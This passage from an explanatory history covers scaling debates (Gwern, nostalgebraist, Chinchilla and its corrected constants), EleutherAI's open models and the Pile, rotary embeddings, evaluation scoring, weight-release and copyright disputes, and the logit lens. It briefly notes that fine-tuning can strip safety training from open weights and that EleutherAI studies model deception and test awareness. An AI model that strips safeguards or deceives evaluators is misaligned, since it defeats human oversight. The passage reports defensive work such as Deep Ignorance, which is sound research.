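where C is the computing used in training, in petaflop/s-days (10¹⁵ operations a second for a day). Each tenfold increase in computing cuts the loss by about 10%. Gwern had expected the gains to tail off by about 100 billion weights. GPT-3 was well past that size, and the curve had not bent.

By OpenAI's formula, GPT-3's 3,640 petaflop/s-days of training give a loss of 1.73, and a thousand times more computing would lower it to about 1.24. Gwern put GPT-2's loss at 3.3 and concluded that GPT-3 had roughly halved it, but he had mixed his units. His GPT-2 figure is in bits, which use base-2 logarithms, while the formula gives nats, which use natural logarithms. In nats, GPT-2's loss was about 2.3, so GPT-3 cut it by closer to a quarter. The error doesn't affect his forecast, because 1.73 and 1.24 both come from the formula. If anything, the correction strengthens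 the forecast, since the next drop, of 28%, would be slightly bigger than the one between GPT-2 and GPT-3.

Gwern also explained why a lower loss should make a model more intelligent. Early in training, a model improves quickly by learning which letters are common, then how to spell, then which words occur together. Later improvements are tiny and harder to achieve. He gave the example of a sentence in which Janelle eats ice cream "because he likes sweet things". Any reader would notice the wrong pronoun, but always getting such pronouns right instead of guessing would lower a model's loss by less than 0.02 bits per character. He put human performance at about 0.7 bits per character. To match it, a model would have to avoid all the mistakes that people don't make, including mistakes about cause and effect or about who in a story is still alive.

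Gwern admitted that this argument alone had never convinced him, since the necessary scale might have required more text than exists or an impossibly large model. After GPT-3, he believed that scale was within reach. He expected researchers to go 100 to 1,000 times further, and thought that models with trillions of weights were affordable at $10 million to $100 million each. He thought it unlikely that GPT-3 would start an arms race leading to models trained on video and images as well as text and placed inside agents that learned thousands of tasks by reinforcement.

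He thought so because most researchers had ignored or dismissed GPT-3. By his account, the standard benchmarks did not show what was new about it, and its training cost of around $5 million seemed extravagant to people used to small experiments. Many experts had also said for years that brute force could not work, and he accused them of caring more about sounding respectable than about making predictions that could fail. Google Brain and DeepMind had the money and the hardware, but he believed they lacked the conviction. Google Brain wanted useful products soon, and DeepMind expected to build intelligence one brain-like module at a time.

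These were guesses about other people's motives, and the one about DeepMind was soon out of date. On 26 October 2020 Gwern noted that no model had come near GPT-3. In November 2020 DeepMind began training Gopher, a model with 280 billion weights, which it announced in December 2021.

### nostalgebraist's doubts

The pseudonymous nostalgebraist worked in natural language processing, ran a Tumblr bot built on GPT-2, and later devised the logit lens, a way to read a model's intermediate predictions. The post *GPT-3: a disappointing paper* (nostalgebraist, 2020) argued that GPT-3 was only a bigger GPT-2, and that everyone in the field already knew from GPT-2 that making transformers much larger produced surprising results.

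He was most sceptical about few-shot learning, the paper's main result. On SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, GPT-3 did better with one solved example than with none, but further examples added little. He thought a model that was learning from the prompt should have kept improving. The arithmetic tests puzzled him more, because OpenAI had put 50 solved sums in each prompt. He argued that a model that had learned arithmetic in training would not need so many, while one that worked out the rules from the examples had a general reasoning ability that deserved far more attention than the paper gave it. He proposed testing whether GPT-3 could work out rules this way by using invented arithmetics, in which the symbols had unfamiliar meanings.

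A reader, dxu, replied that on several tests scores had improved little or not at all across the smaller models and then jumped with the largest, so a flat curve might rise later. nostalgebraist went back to the graphs and saw only noise. Neither could run the models again to check, a serious drawback of working from other people's graphs.

He later reviewed the post and stood by most of it, but withdrew his remark that the paper was "about the least interesting transformer paper" imaginable that year. He also admitted that he had misread OpenAI's intentions. He had assumed nobody would use few-shot prompts for practical work when they could fine-tune a model, so the API surprised him.

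He replied to Gwern in *larger language models may disappoint you* (2021), signed "nost". He agreed that the loss would keep falling and that a perfect predictor of text would have most human abilities, but he saw no good evidence that models were improving fast enough for this to matter soon. Like Reynolds and McDonell, he thought that a prompt partly tests whether a model can identify the task the user intends. Larger models do this better, so some of their higher scores might not reflect greater ability. On most of OpenAI's tests, GPT-3 did about as well as a fine-tuned BERT-Large, an older Google model 500 times smaller. Either GPT-3 was much more capable than its results with those prompts suggested, or the extra size had achieved very little.

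He predicted that larger models would be "highly impactful, but banal". He expected them to automate routine writing but remain weak at abstract reasoning, and wrote that "little will come of it". By the time he published the draft in November 2021, he no longer endorsed all of it. He had written that scaling almost never produced sudden new abilities, but added a note that early results from BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, showed some abilities appearing abruptly at around 100 billion weights.

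### Gopher, Chinchilla and the shortage of data

Gwern and nostalgebraist had argued mainly about model size. In March 2022, DeepMind's *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues) shifted the argument to data. It examined how to divide a fixed compute budget between a larger model and more training text. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of weights and D the number of training tokens, so on a fixed budget, doubling one means halving the other. OpenAI's earlier scaling work had recommended using a tenfold increase in compute to train a model 5.5 times as large on only 1.8 times as much text. After training over 400 models, Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that model size and text should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each.

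To test this, DeepMind trained Chinchilla with the same amount of compute as Gopher. Chinchilla had 70 billion weights, a quarter as many as Gopher, and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens instead of 300 billion. It scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, against Gopher's 60.0%. GPT-3 and most of its larger successors had also been trained on about 300 billion tokens. EleutherAI's much smaller GPT-NeoX, released a month before the paper, was an exception, with more than 20 training tokens per weight.

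On 31 July 2022 nostalgebraist posted *chinchilla's wild implications* on LessWrong. He argued that a shortage of data, rather than of weights, was now holding language models back, and that many recent models were wastefully large. His argument relied on a formula that Hoffmann and colleagues had fitted to their training runs:

L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

L is the loss in nats per token. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because nobody can know exactly what a writer will put next. A/Nᵃ is the extra loss from having a limited number of weights, and it shrinks as the model grows. B/Dᵇ is the extra loss from training on limited text. The published constants were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

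For Gopher, the model term is 406.4 / (280 billion)^0.34, or 0.052, and the data term is 410.7 / (300 billion)^0.28, or 0.251. Limited data therefore added almost five times as much to Gopher's loss as limited model size did. For Chinchilla, the terms are 0.083 and 0.163. Compared with Gopher, its smaller size raised the loss by 0.031, but its extra training text lowered it by 0.088.

The constants also imply that no model trained on Gopher's 300 billion tokens could beat Chinchilla, whatever its size. An infinitely large model would have a model term of zero, but its loss would still be 1.941, compared with 1.937 for Chinchilla.

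### The faulty constants

Two years later, four researchers at the non-profit Epoch AI checked the formula in *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024), also without training any models. They took a scatter plot from DeepMind's PDF in which each dot stood for a training run, and recovered the run's model size and compute from the dot's position and its loss from the dot's colour. This gave them 245 runs, with losses accurate to about 0.01. They excluded five outliers and fitted the same formula to the rest.

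The published constants fitted the points badly. DeepMind had also reported such narrow error margins that it would have needed around 600,000 training runs to justify them, and it had probably done fewer than 500. Part of the problem was rounding, since DeepMind had calculated b as 0.2849 but printed 0.28. The fitting program had also stopped too early, because the researchers had averaged the errors across runs instead of adding them up. Besiroglu and colleagues obtained E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, a = 0.3478 and b = 0.3658, which change the sums considerably:

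| Part of the loss | Gopher, published constants | Gopher, corrected | Chinchilla, published constants | Chinchilla, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unavoidable | 1.690 | 1.817 | 1.690 | 1.817 |
| Too small a model | 0.052 | 0.050 | 0.083 | 0.081 |
| Too little data | 0.251 | 0.132 | 0.163 | 0.075 |
| Total | 1.99 | 2.00 | 1.94 | 1.97 |

With the corrected constants, Gopher still lost more from lack of data than from lack of size, but by a factor of 2.6 instead of nearly five. The published constants implied that Chinchilla also lost twice as much from lack of data as from lack of size, but the corrected terms are roughly equal.

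With the corrected constants, Chinchilla's model size and amount of training text are close to the best possible balance. For a fixed computing budget, the loss is lowest when the model term times its exponent equals the data term times its exponent. Both products are about 0.028 for Chinchilla with the corrected constants. With the published ones they are 0.028 and 0.046, so DeepMind's formula implied that Chinchilla needed more text.

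The corrected constants also contradict the claim that no model could beat Chinchilla on Gopher's data. With them, an infinitely large model trained on 300 billion tokens would reach a loss of 1.949, below Chinchilla's 1.974. A model with about 2.2 trillion weights would match Chinchilla but take nearly seven times as much computing to train, so adding text was still much more efficient. These are long extrapolations, since DeepMind's fitted runs stopped at around 16 billion weights, and B in particular is very uncertain, with a standard error of 1,293.

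The practical advice to use about 20 tokens per weight is better supported. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) fitted the formula to runs on C4, a public collection of web text, and found that the best use of Gopher's computing budget was 70 billion weights and 1.37 trillion tokens, almost exactly Chinchilla's design. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) also confirmed the original guidance. The best ratio is less certain for much larger budgets. At 10²⁶ operations, about 170 times Chinchilla's budget, Besiroglu and colleagues could only narrow it to between 4 and 40 tokens per weight.

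### The forecasts against later evidence

Gwern was right about the amount of scaling. Meta reported using 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train its largest Llama 3.1 model in 2024, about 120 times GPT-3's total. In October 2025 an editor's note in *The Scaling Hypothesis* answered his question about an arms race with "Roughly, yes". He was less right about what the computing would produce. Moonshot's Kimi K2, released in 2025, has a trillion weights but uses only 32 billion of them for any one token. Much of the added computing went into training on more data instead, as nostalgebraist's reading of Chinchilla implied it should. Alibaba trained its 2025 Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens, 26 times as many as Chinchilla.

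Training on 20 tokens per weight gives the lowest loss for a given training budget, but this ratio ignores the cost of running the model afterwards. Developers now often train small models on far more tokens than the ratio recommends because small models are cheaper to run (*Agentic Large Language Models*, 2026). Researchers have also improved on the Chinchilla formula. On one set of training runs, *Skaling* (2026) reports errors about a third as large as that formula's when predicting the loss of models bigger than those in the fit, although the most distant predictions improved very little.

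In his Chinchilla post, nostalgebraist had also worried that text might run out, and complained that nobody seemed to know how much there was. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that there were about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text written by people, and that developers would exhaust them between 2026 and 2032. Developers have since stretched the supply, and the shortage, though real, has not stopped progress so far. Alibaba extracted text from PDFs and had earlier models write some of Qwen3's training data. The researchers who fitted the formula to C4 also found that training on the same text up to four times was nearly as good as having new text.

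His forecast that little would come of abstract reasoning has done badly. It is hard to reconcile with the mathematical problem that OpenAI's reasoning model solved in May 2026. In his defence, he was writing about making language models larger, and the models that succeeded also had reinforcement learning. Their success does not show that size and data alone would have been enough. Gwern had at least imagined adding reinforcement learning to a large pretrained model.

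It is much harder to show that Gwern or nostalgebraist influenced the labs. Gwern says that Ilya Sutskever and Dario Amodei at OpenAI believed in scaling before he did. DeepMind started on Gopher late enough to have read his essay, but there is no documented link. DeepMind's researchers had called for larger datasets four months before nostalgebraist's post, so he was explaining their conclusion to a wider audience. The best-documented response from lab staff is to the Epoch AI replication. Sebastian Borgeaud, one of the Chinchilla paper's lead authors, publicly confirmed that the fitting program had stopped too early.

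## Open models and datasets built by volunteers

People who argued about GPT-3 from OpenAI's graphs could not rerun the models to check. Other outsiders dealt with the lack of access by training their own models and giving the weights away. They began with GPT-2 in the spring of 2019, while OpenAI was still withholding the larger versions.

### Two attempts to copy GPT-2

Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, trained a full-size copy of GPT-2 on Google's donated chips. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, he announced that he would publish it on 1 July 2019 unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to. He had already released two smaller models, one of them slightly larger than any model OpenAI had published by then.

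Three OpenAI researchers talked with Leahy for an hour but didn't persuade him. He changed his mind after talking to Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on AI safety. He still believed most of what he had written about GPT-2, but he now thought that somebody would one day build a truly dangerous model, and that researchers needed to get used to respecting each other's safety concerns before then.

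The model also turned out to be poor. In an *Addendum* to his posts, Leahy admitted that he had let training text leak into his tests and had taken his published samples from a version halfway through training. With OpenAI's help, he obtained proper perplexity scores. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so lower is better. A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

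| Test | Leahy's model | Smallest GPT-2 | Full GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText-2 | 43.79 | 29.41 | 18.67 |
| LAMBADA | 109.47 | 35.13 | 8.63 |
| Penn Treebank | 202.29 | 65.85 | 36.51 |

(The scores for the smallest GPT-2 come from OpenAI's original paper.)

Leahy's model was much worse than the one OpenAI had released in February, so withholding it protected nobody, and he called the decision mostly symbolic. He had followed OpenAI's paper closely, but the paper left out too much detail for his copy to match the original.

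Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, master's students at Brown University, did better that August. They are a borderline case of independent researchers, since they were studying computer science and two Brown academics co-authored their report, but neither had worked on language models before. They adapted the code and settings of Grover, a model that other academics had built to write and detect fake news. Their report, *OpenGPT-2*, put the cost at about $50,000 in cloud computing, which Google donated. They reported perplexities similar to GPT-2's on most test sets, and published the weights more than two months before OpenAI published its own.

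OpenAI had not released its training text either, so the students made a substitute called OpenWebText. They collected pages linked from Reddit, as OpenAI had, then removed Wikipedia articles, near-duplicates and anything shorter than 128 tokens. The dataset outlasted the model, and Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023) describes a new wave of interest in the dataset after chatbots became popular.

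### EleutherAI's first plans

In July 2020 Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao set up a Discord server for people who wanted to copy GPT-3 in the open. They called it LibreAI and soon renamed it EleutherAI, after the Greek word for liberty. Leahy still had access to Google's TPUs from his GPT-2 project, and the founders wanted to see how far they could get with them.

EleutherAI's *Onboarding*, an early guide for volunteers, outlines a plan for a model with a trillion weights. Scaling GPT-3's training compute in proportion to model size gave an estimate of 20,800 petaflop/s-days, or about 192 days on a very large TPU cluster running at perfect efficiency. The volunteers couldn't yet get their copies of GPT-2 to reach the expected loss. One of them had prepared the training text again from scratch and got the same poor result, so the data was probably not the cause. They were also struggling with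 Mesh TensorFlow, a Google library for splitting one model across many chips. By their count, only about three public models had used it.

### The Pile

OpenAI had described GPT-3's training text only in outline, so EleutherAI's volunteers assembled their own. They published it as the Pile on January 1, 2021. It contains 825 gibibytes of mostly English text from 22 sources.

| Source | Size (GiB) | Share of training text |
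|---|---|---|
| Web pages from Common Crawl | 227 | 18.1% |
| Biomedical papers (PubMed Central) | 90 | 14.4% |
| Books3 | 101 | 12.1% |
| Pages linked from Reddit (OpenWebText2) | 63 | 10.0% |
| Preprints in maths, physics and computing | 56 | 9.0% |
| Computer code from GitHub | 95 | 7.6% |
| US court opinions | 51 | 6.1% |
| Questions and answers from Stack Exchange | 32 | 5.1% |
| Fourteen smaller sources | 109 | 17.6% |

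The shares don't match the sizes because a model trains on some sources more than once. For example, it makes three passes through Wikipedia for each pass through the web pages.

Most large models of the time learned mainly from Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages. In *The Pile*, Gao, Biderman and colleagues (2021) argued that a mixture of smaller, better collections would give a model wider knowledge. They chose several sources to fix particular weaknesses. GPT-3 was bad at maths, so they added maths problems from DeepMind. It could write plausible code even though OpenAI had not deliberately collected any, so they expected a model trained on GitHub to do better. They included books because a model needs long documents to learn how distant passages relate.

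To test the Pile's mixture of sources, EleutherAI trained three models with 1.3 billion parameters, one each on 40-gigabyte samples of the Pile, raw Common Crawl and CC-100, a filtered version of Common Crawl. The Pile model had a perplexity of 5.59 on WikiText, compared with 8.27 for the CC-100 model and 11.75 for the raw Common Crawl model. On LAMBADA, which tests predicting the last word of a passage, its accuracy was 50.1%, barely above the CC-100 model's 49.7%. It also did much better than the other two on text held back from the Pile, but they had been trained on little text of that kind.

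A model trained on raw web text surprisingly did better on this held-out text than one trained on CC-100. CC-100's makers had removed pages that a model trained on Wikipedia predicted too poorly or too well. Gao and colleagues suspected that this filtering had removed much of the web's variety along with the low-quality text.

### From GPT-Neo to GPT-J

EleutherAI used the donated TPUs to train two models on the Pile, both called GPT-Neo. The volunteers thought of the models as practice and left them on a hard drive for months. When they released the models on 21 March 2021, the public interest surprised them.

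| Model | Released | Weights | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo | March 2021 | 1.3 billion | 380 billion |
| GPT-Neo | March 2021 | 2.7 billion | 420 billion |
| GPT-J | June 2021 | 6 billion | 402 billion |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | February 2022 | 20 billion | about 472 billion |

For GPT-J, Ben Wang abandoned Mesh TensorFlow and wrote a simpler codebase with JAX, a newer Google library. GPT-J performed about as well as Curie, the GPT-3 model of similar size, but was much better at arithmetic, probably because the Pile contains so much maths.

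In 2022, Yasaman Razeghi and other academics found that GPT-J did arithmetic far more accurately when the numbers involved appeared often in its training data, the Pile. In some cases the difference was more than 70 percentage points, which suggests that the model had partly memorised its arithmetic. The researchers could count how often numbers appeared because EleutherAI had published the Pile, and nobody outside OpenAI could do the same for GPT-3.

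### GPT-NeoX-20B

For a larger model, EleutherAI needed the graphics processors that CoreWeave had promised. EleutherAI had announced the agreement, which involved no payment, the day after the Pile came out. It told its members that in return it would thank the company prominently, try to make a smaller version of the model that was cheaper to run, and publish the weights. A global chip shortage then delayed the hardware for most of the year.

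The volunteers eventually got 96 Nvidia A100 processors. They spent two weeks getting the network between the processors to work, and started training a model with 20 billion weights in late 2021. They left the live training charts public without telling anyone. The first person they saw notice the charts was an anonymous 4chan user, whom the other users ignored for over a week.

The volunteers wanted to keep every checkpoint, a copy of the weights saved partway through training, so that researchers could study how the model developed. Each copy took up 40 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, but they had forgotten to plan for storage and the disk could not hold them all. They decided to move old checkpoints elsewhere by hand, but more than once they forgot, the disk filled up and the run crashed. They also discovered too late that a coding mistake had given each layer two separate normalisation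 steps (which rescale the numbers going in) instead of a shared one. Small tests suggested that this made no difference.

EleutherAI had planned to stop training after one pass through the Pile, roughly the amount of text OpenAI had used for GPT-3. But the loss was still falling, so the volunteers started a second pass. *GPT-NeoX-20B* (Black, Biderman and colleagues, 2022) reports 150,000 training steps of about 3.15 million tokens each, or 472 billion tokens in total, although EleutherAI's later history of the project gives 400 billion. Either figure puts the model close to Chinchilla's ratio of training tokens to parameters, which EleutherAI admits it reached by luck.

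The group released the weights on 9 February 2022. It had announced the model a week earlier in a blog post which said that NeoX did worse on standard language tests than FairSeq 13B, a smaller model from Meta. The scores were wrong. During training, the volunteers had split the model across several processors, and a bug in the code that joined the pieces together had damaged it. They used the unjoined model for their paper, and these are some of its results, as percentages, with no solved examples in the prompt:

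| Test | GPT-J, 6B | GPT-3 Curie, about 6.7B | FairSeq, 13B | NeoX, 20B | GPT-3, 175B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA | 68.3 | 69.3 | 70.9 | 72.0 | 75.2 |
| HellaSwag (plausible endings) | 51.8 | 50.5 | 55.4 | 53.5 | 59.2 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 17.0 | 19.6 | 27.0 | 25.9 | 40.9 |
| ARC Challenge (school science) | 34.0 | 33.4 | 34.5 | 38.0 | 43.5 |
| Two-digit addition | 23.8 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 57.0 | 76.9 |

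NeoX beat FairSeq 13B on 22 of 32 tests and lost on four. It was still clearly behind on HellaSwag, and Black and colleagues could not say why, although EleutherAI's history gives the impression that the bug explained all of its apparent weakness. People who had read only the blog post kept asking about the model's disappointing scores long afterwards.

The full GPT-3 had almost nine times as many weights as NeoX and took more than five times as much computing to train. EleutherAI never trained a model of that size. In May 2022, Meta published OPT-175B, a deliberate copy of GPT-3, and gave researchers the weights on request.

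### Rotary position embeddings

GPT-J and NeoX represent word order differently from GPT-3. In the attention step, a transformer multiplies each token's vector by one learned matrix to get a query and by another to get a key. The dot product of one token's query with another's key (found by multiplying the matching entries and adding the results) determines how much information passes between the two tokens. This calculation doesn't itself depend on where the tokens are, so in GPT-2 and GPT-3, OpenAI had the model learn a separate vector for each position and add it to the vector of the token there.

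Rotary embeddings build the position into the queries and keys. Take two entries of a query and treat them as a point q on a plane. If the token is at position m, rotate the point around the origin by an angle mθ. Do the same with the matching entries k of a key at position n, using the angle nθ. With R(a) standing for a rotation by angle a, the dot product becomes

(R(mθ)q) · (R(nθ)k) = qᵀ R(mθ)ᵀ R(nθ) k = qᵀ R((n − m)θ) k.

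The last step works because transposing a rotation reverses it and the angles of successive rotations add. The result depends on the two positions only through the distance n − m.

If θ is 10° and q and k are both (1, 0), then at positions 7 and 4 they have turned by 70° and 40°. They are 30° apart, so their dot product is cos 30°, or 0.87. At positions 107 and 104 they have turned by 1,070° and 1,040°, which are still 30° apart, so the dot product is the same. A model that learns to attend to the token three places back can therefore do so anywhere in a text.

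One pair of entries would not be enough, since at 10° per token a distance of 36 looks the same as no distance at all. The method therefore rotates many pairs at different speeds,

θᵢ = 10000^(−2i/d), for i = 0, 1, 2, …,

where d is the number of entries rotated. The fastest pair turns by one radian (about 57°) per token and helps to tell neighbours apart. The slowest turns by only a few ten-thousandths of a radian or less, so it takes tens of thousands of tokens to come full circle. None of these angles has to be learned.

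Jianlin Su, who worked at the Shenzhen company Zhuiyi, developed rotary position embedding in Chinese-language posts on his personal blog in early 2021. He is a borderline case of an independent researcher, because his job was in language processing but his employer was not a leading lab. *RoFormer*, an English paper he wrote with colleagues, described the method in April 2021. EleutherAI's volunteers published their own English explanation that month, credited Su, and reported that the method had worked well in their tests. They then used it in GPT-J, where they rotated only a quarter of the entries in each query and key vector, and found that this gave the best balance of quality and speed.

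Google adopted rotary embeddings for PaLM in 2022, and Meta for LLaMA in 2023. Meta credited Su with the method in its paper but named "GPTNeo" as the model that inspired the choice. It must have meant NeoX, since the original GPT-Neo models used learned positions. The acknowledgment is unusually direct evidence that a lab took a design choice from volunteers. Alibaba still used the method in its Qwen3 models in 2025.

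### The evaluation harness

EleutherAI's volunteers wrote the Language Model Evaluation Harness to compare their models with other people's. The program runs the same set of standard tests on any model, including models accessed through an API.

A base model given a multiple-choice question may not reply with any of the options, so the harness usually works from probabilities. It places each possible answer after the question and adds up the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens,

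score = Σ log p(aₜ | question, a₁, …, aₜ₋₁),

then counts the highest-scoring answer as the model's choice. Every token adds a negative number, which puts long answers at a disadvantage, so the harness can also divide the score by the answer's length.

While testing NeoX, the volunteers found that the scoring method greatly affected the results. The recommended method for MMLU's exam questions compares the probabilities of the letters A to D. When the volunteers instead compared the probabilities of the answers themselves, such as "Branch of the thyrocervical trunk" rather than "C", scores rose sharply. EleutherAI described the difference as comparable to scaling a model from 6.7 billion to 175 billion weights. A model can evidently favour the right answer without being able to match it to its letter.

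The effect can also go the other way. In June 2023 the AI company Hugging Face compared ways of scoring MMLU for its public leaderboard, which ran on the harness. NeoX got 26% with letters, about the same as guessing, and 33% with full answers. Meta's LLaMA, at 65 billion weights, got 64% with letters but only 49% with full answers. Comparing MMLU scores from different sources is therefore of little use unless the scoring method is the same.

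Black and colleagues also corrected a claim about MMLU. MMLU's creators had reported that solved examples in the prompt did not help, but they had tested only GPT-3. NeoX and FairSeq both improved substantially with five examples.

### Pythia and its checkpoints

EleutherAI offered NeoX's partly trained checkpoints to anyone who asked but, by its own account, received no serious requests. Stella Biderman nevertheless led a project designed around checkpoints and released the resulting Pythia models on 16 December 2022. The largest had about 12 billion weights.

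EleutherAI trained all the Pythia models on the same 300 billion or so tokens in the same order, saved 154 checkpoints of each, and published the order of the training text. A researcher can therefore pick a sentence from that text, work out when each model was trained on it, and compare the weights before and after. This is not possible with models such as GPT-2, which were released only in finished form.

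Biderman and colleagues demonstrated this in a 2023 paper. They found that whether a model read a text early or late in training made almost no difference to how likely it was to memorise it. They also found a strong link between how often a fact appeared in the Pile and how accurately models answered questions about it, but only after about 65,000 of the 143,000 training steps, and only in models with at least 2.8 billion weights. In a third experiment, they repeated the last part of training from late checkpoints with masculine pronouns changed to feminine ones. This reduced the models' measured gender bias, and because everything else stayed the same, they could attribute the reduction to the pronouns.

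EleutherAI had been a hobby group, but in early 2023 it became a non-profit research institute funded by donations and grants. Several leaders had left for companies, and EleutherAI explained that most contributors could not keep up research on top of a forty-hour job. From that point on, its paid staff are borderline cases of independent researchers.

### Whether to release the weights

In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) gave OpenAI's reasons for releasing GPT-2 in stages. Larger models produce coherent text more reliably, which would also make them more useful for fake news and spam. The delay gave the public time to become more suspicious of what it read. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* supported the company and objected to the common view that access to AI is good in itself.

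Gokaslan and colleagues replied that withholding a model only works if it is hard to copy, and two beginners had just copied GPT-2. They also argued that defenders needed large language models because these were the best tools for detecting text written by other language models. In November, Solaiman and colleagues accepted part of this argument, writing that "security through obscurity" was no longer a valid strategy for GPT-2. The argument is much weaker for GPT-3. Nearly two years passed before Meta published its copy, so withholding GPT-3's weights did delay access, at least for people outside well-funded companies.

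EleutherAI's case for releasing NeoX relied more on the model's value for research. Black and colleagues listed studies of memorisation, bias and models' internal workings that had depended on earlier public models. They expected the release to do little for the leading labs, which already had stronger models. They thought the most valuable secret was that scaling worked at all, and OpenAI had revealed that when it published its GPT-3 results. This also helps explain why Leahy, who had withheld a weak model in 2019 for the sake of good norms, later helped release a much stronger one.

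Black and colleagues also argued that companies and governments able to train such models were far more likely to do large-scale harm with them than "a random individual". This is less convincing, because public weights are available to everyone at once, including organised criminals, and a developer cannot take them back. Black and colleagues acknowledged that their conclusion depended on the circumstances of this release, and told other developers to think carefully about their own releases.

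OpenAI found no evidence that the early fears about GPT-2 had come true, though its researchers acknowledged that they could not see what governments or skilled criminals were doing. Willison (2024), in *GPT-2 five years later*, discusses an essay in which Jack Clark, one of the OpenAI staff involved, looked back on the decision. Willison highlights the lesson that people can be right about what is coming and still get the timing badly wrong. By then a programmer could train the smallest GPT-2 from scratch in 90 minutes for $20, according to Willison (2024), in *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20*.

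Staged release also has practical weaknesses. Stability AI planned to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before publishing the weights, but somebody leaked them after 12 days, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

### Copyright and the Pile

The argument over the Pile has been about who owned the text. Books3, the Pile's third-largest source by share, contained nearly 200,000 titles from Bibliotik, a private site for sharing pirated books. Shawn Presser had made the copy available. The volunteers knew about the risk early on and discussed in their onboarding guide how to get books from Libgen, another pirate library, "without inviting legal trouble".

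Gao and colleagues listed whether each source's authors had agreed to its use and whether collecting the text complied with the website's terms of service. Five sources met neither condition: Books3, OpenWebText2, film subtitles, YouTube subtitles and a collection of self-published books. Together they make up a quarter of the training text. Gao and colleagues argued that their use was fair under US law because it was non-commercial and transformed the books for a different purpose, and because a model needs whole texts to learn long-range connections. They also pointed out that distributing other people's text posed a separate legal risk from training on it, one that machine-learning researchers rarely discussed.

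The non-commercial part of the defence did not cover everyone who downloaded the Pile. Meta said in its LLaMA paper that it had trained the model on Books3. In August 2023 the site that hosted Books3 removed it after a complaint from a Danish anti-piracy group. That October several authors, including the former Arkansas governor Mike Huckabee, sued EleutherAI, Meta, Microsoft and Bloomberg, but they later dropped EleutherAI from the case.

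Two US judges ruled on similar questions in June 2025. In a case against Anthropic, which had also downloaded Books3, William Alsup found that training on books was fair use but that building a permanent library of pirated copies was not. Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta, mainly because the authors suing it had shown too little evidence of harm to their sales, and warned that other authors might win. The rulings support Gao and colleagues' claim that training transforms the books, but give much less support to collecting and redistributing pirated copies.

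### EleutherAI since companies took over

NeoX was the largest freely downloadable English language model when it came out. By the end of 2022 it was in a three-way tie for sixth place, and companies have since released much larger models, such as Moonshot's Kimi K2, from 2025, which has fifty times as many weights. EleutherAI welcomed the change, because it had trained large models mainly so that people could study them, and others were now supplying such models.

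In 2026 EleutherAI has 15 full- and part-time staff, who work with about a dozen regular volunteers and outside collaborators, still mostly on a public Discord server. It maintains the harness, runs a yearly mentoring programme for new researchers, and studies problems such as deception and models' awareness of being tested.

The Common Pile, one of EleutherAI's main recent projects, responds to the copyright problem. In June 2025 EleutherAI and its partners released this dataset, which contains eight terabytes of public domain and openly licensed text. They trained two 7-billion-weight models on it and found them comparable to the models of the same size from Meta's first two LLaMA generations. A developer can therefore build a competent small model without pirated books, though Meta had reached that standard two years earlier.

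An old objection to open models is that nobody can control them after release. Safety training protects them only weakly, because anyone with the weights can fine-tune it away. In August 2025, researchers from EleutherAI and the UK's AI Security Institute published *Deep Ignorance*, in which they removed text about dangerous biology before training so that the models never learned it. The resulting models, with 6.9 billion weights, resisted up to 300 million tokens of fine-tuning on the missing material and were not noticeably worse at other subjects. But they could still use dangerous information in the prompt, so filtering would not stop a person who had already found it elsewhere.

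## Reading a model's intermediate guesses with the logit lens

Anyone who downloaded GPT-2 could record every number passed between its layers, but the numbers were unreadable on their own. In 2020 nostalgebraist found that GPT-2's own last step could turn many of them into words. He called the method the logit lens and described it on LessWrong in *interpreting GPT*. It needs no training or labelled examples. Anthropic published a refinement in July 2026.

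### Applying the last step early

In the full-size GPT-2, the residual stream at each position is a vector of 1,600 numbers, and 48 layers add to it in turn. The model then normalises the vector, which puts its numbers on a standard scale, and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, W. This matrix has a column of 1,600 numbers for each of the 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary. A token's logit is the dot product of the normalised vector with that token's column, so it is high when the two vectors point in similar directions.

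If h is the vector after some intermediate layer, the model's final output is

logits = LayerNorm(h + everything the later layers add) W.

The logit lens leaves out the later additions:

LogitLens(h) = LayerNorm(h) W.

The softmax formula turns the result into probabilities, as if the model had stopped at that layer.

The logit lens might not have produced anything sensible. A model could rotate its vectors at every layer and undo the rotations at the end, which would leave its predictions unchanged but turn the intermediate readings into gibberish. nostalgebraist suggested two reasons why GPT-2 doesn't do this. Each layer adds to the vector instead of replacing it, so a direction tends to keep its meaning from one layer to the next. Training also usually penalises the squares of the weights, which favours many small changes over one big one. For example, a single change of size 1 adds 1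 to the penalty, but ten changes of size 0.1 add only 0.1 in total.

### Early guesses in GPT-2

nostalgebraist tried the lens on part of the abstract of the GPT-3 paper. After "GPT-3, an", the early guesses included "enormous" and "massive", where the real text has "autoregressive". After "aut", the model first favoured "oreceptor" and only later settled on the correct "oregressive". After "175", an early guess was "million". The final one was a comma, and the right answer was "billion".

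The wrong guesses were mostly reasonable. The first layers sometimes gave nonsense, but the next ones tended to give words of the right grammatical kind or style. By the middle of the network, the token the model eventually chose was usually among the leading candidates, and the later layers mostly reordered these candidates.

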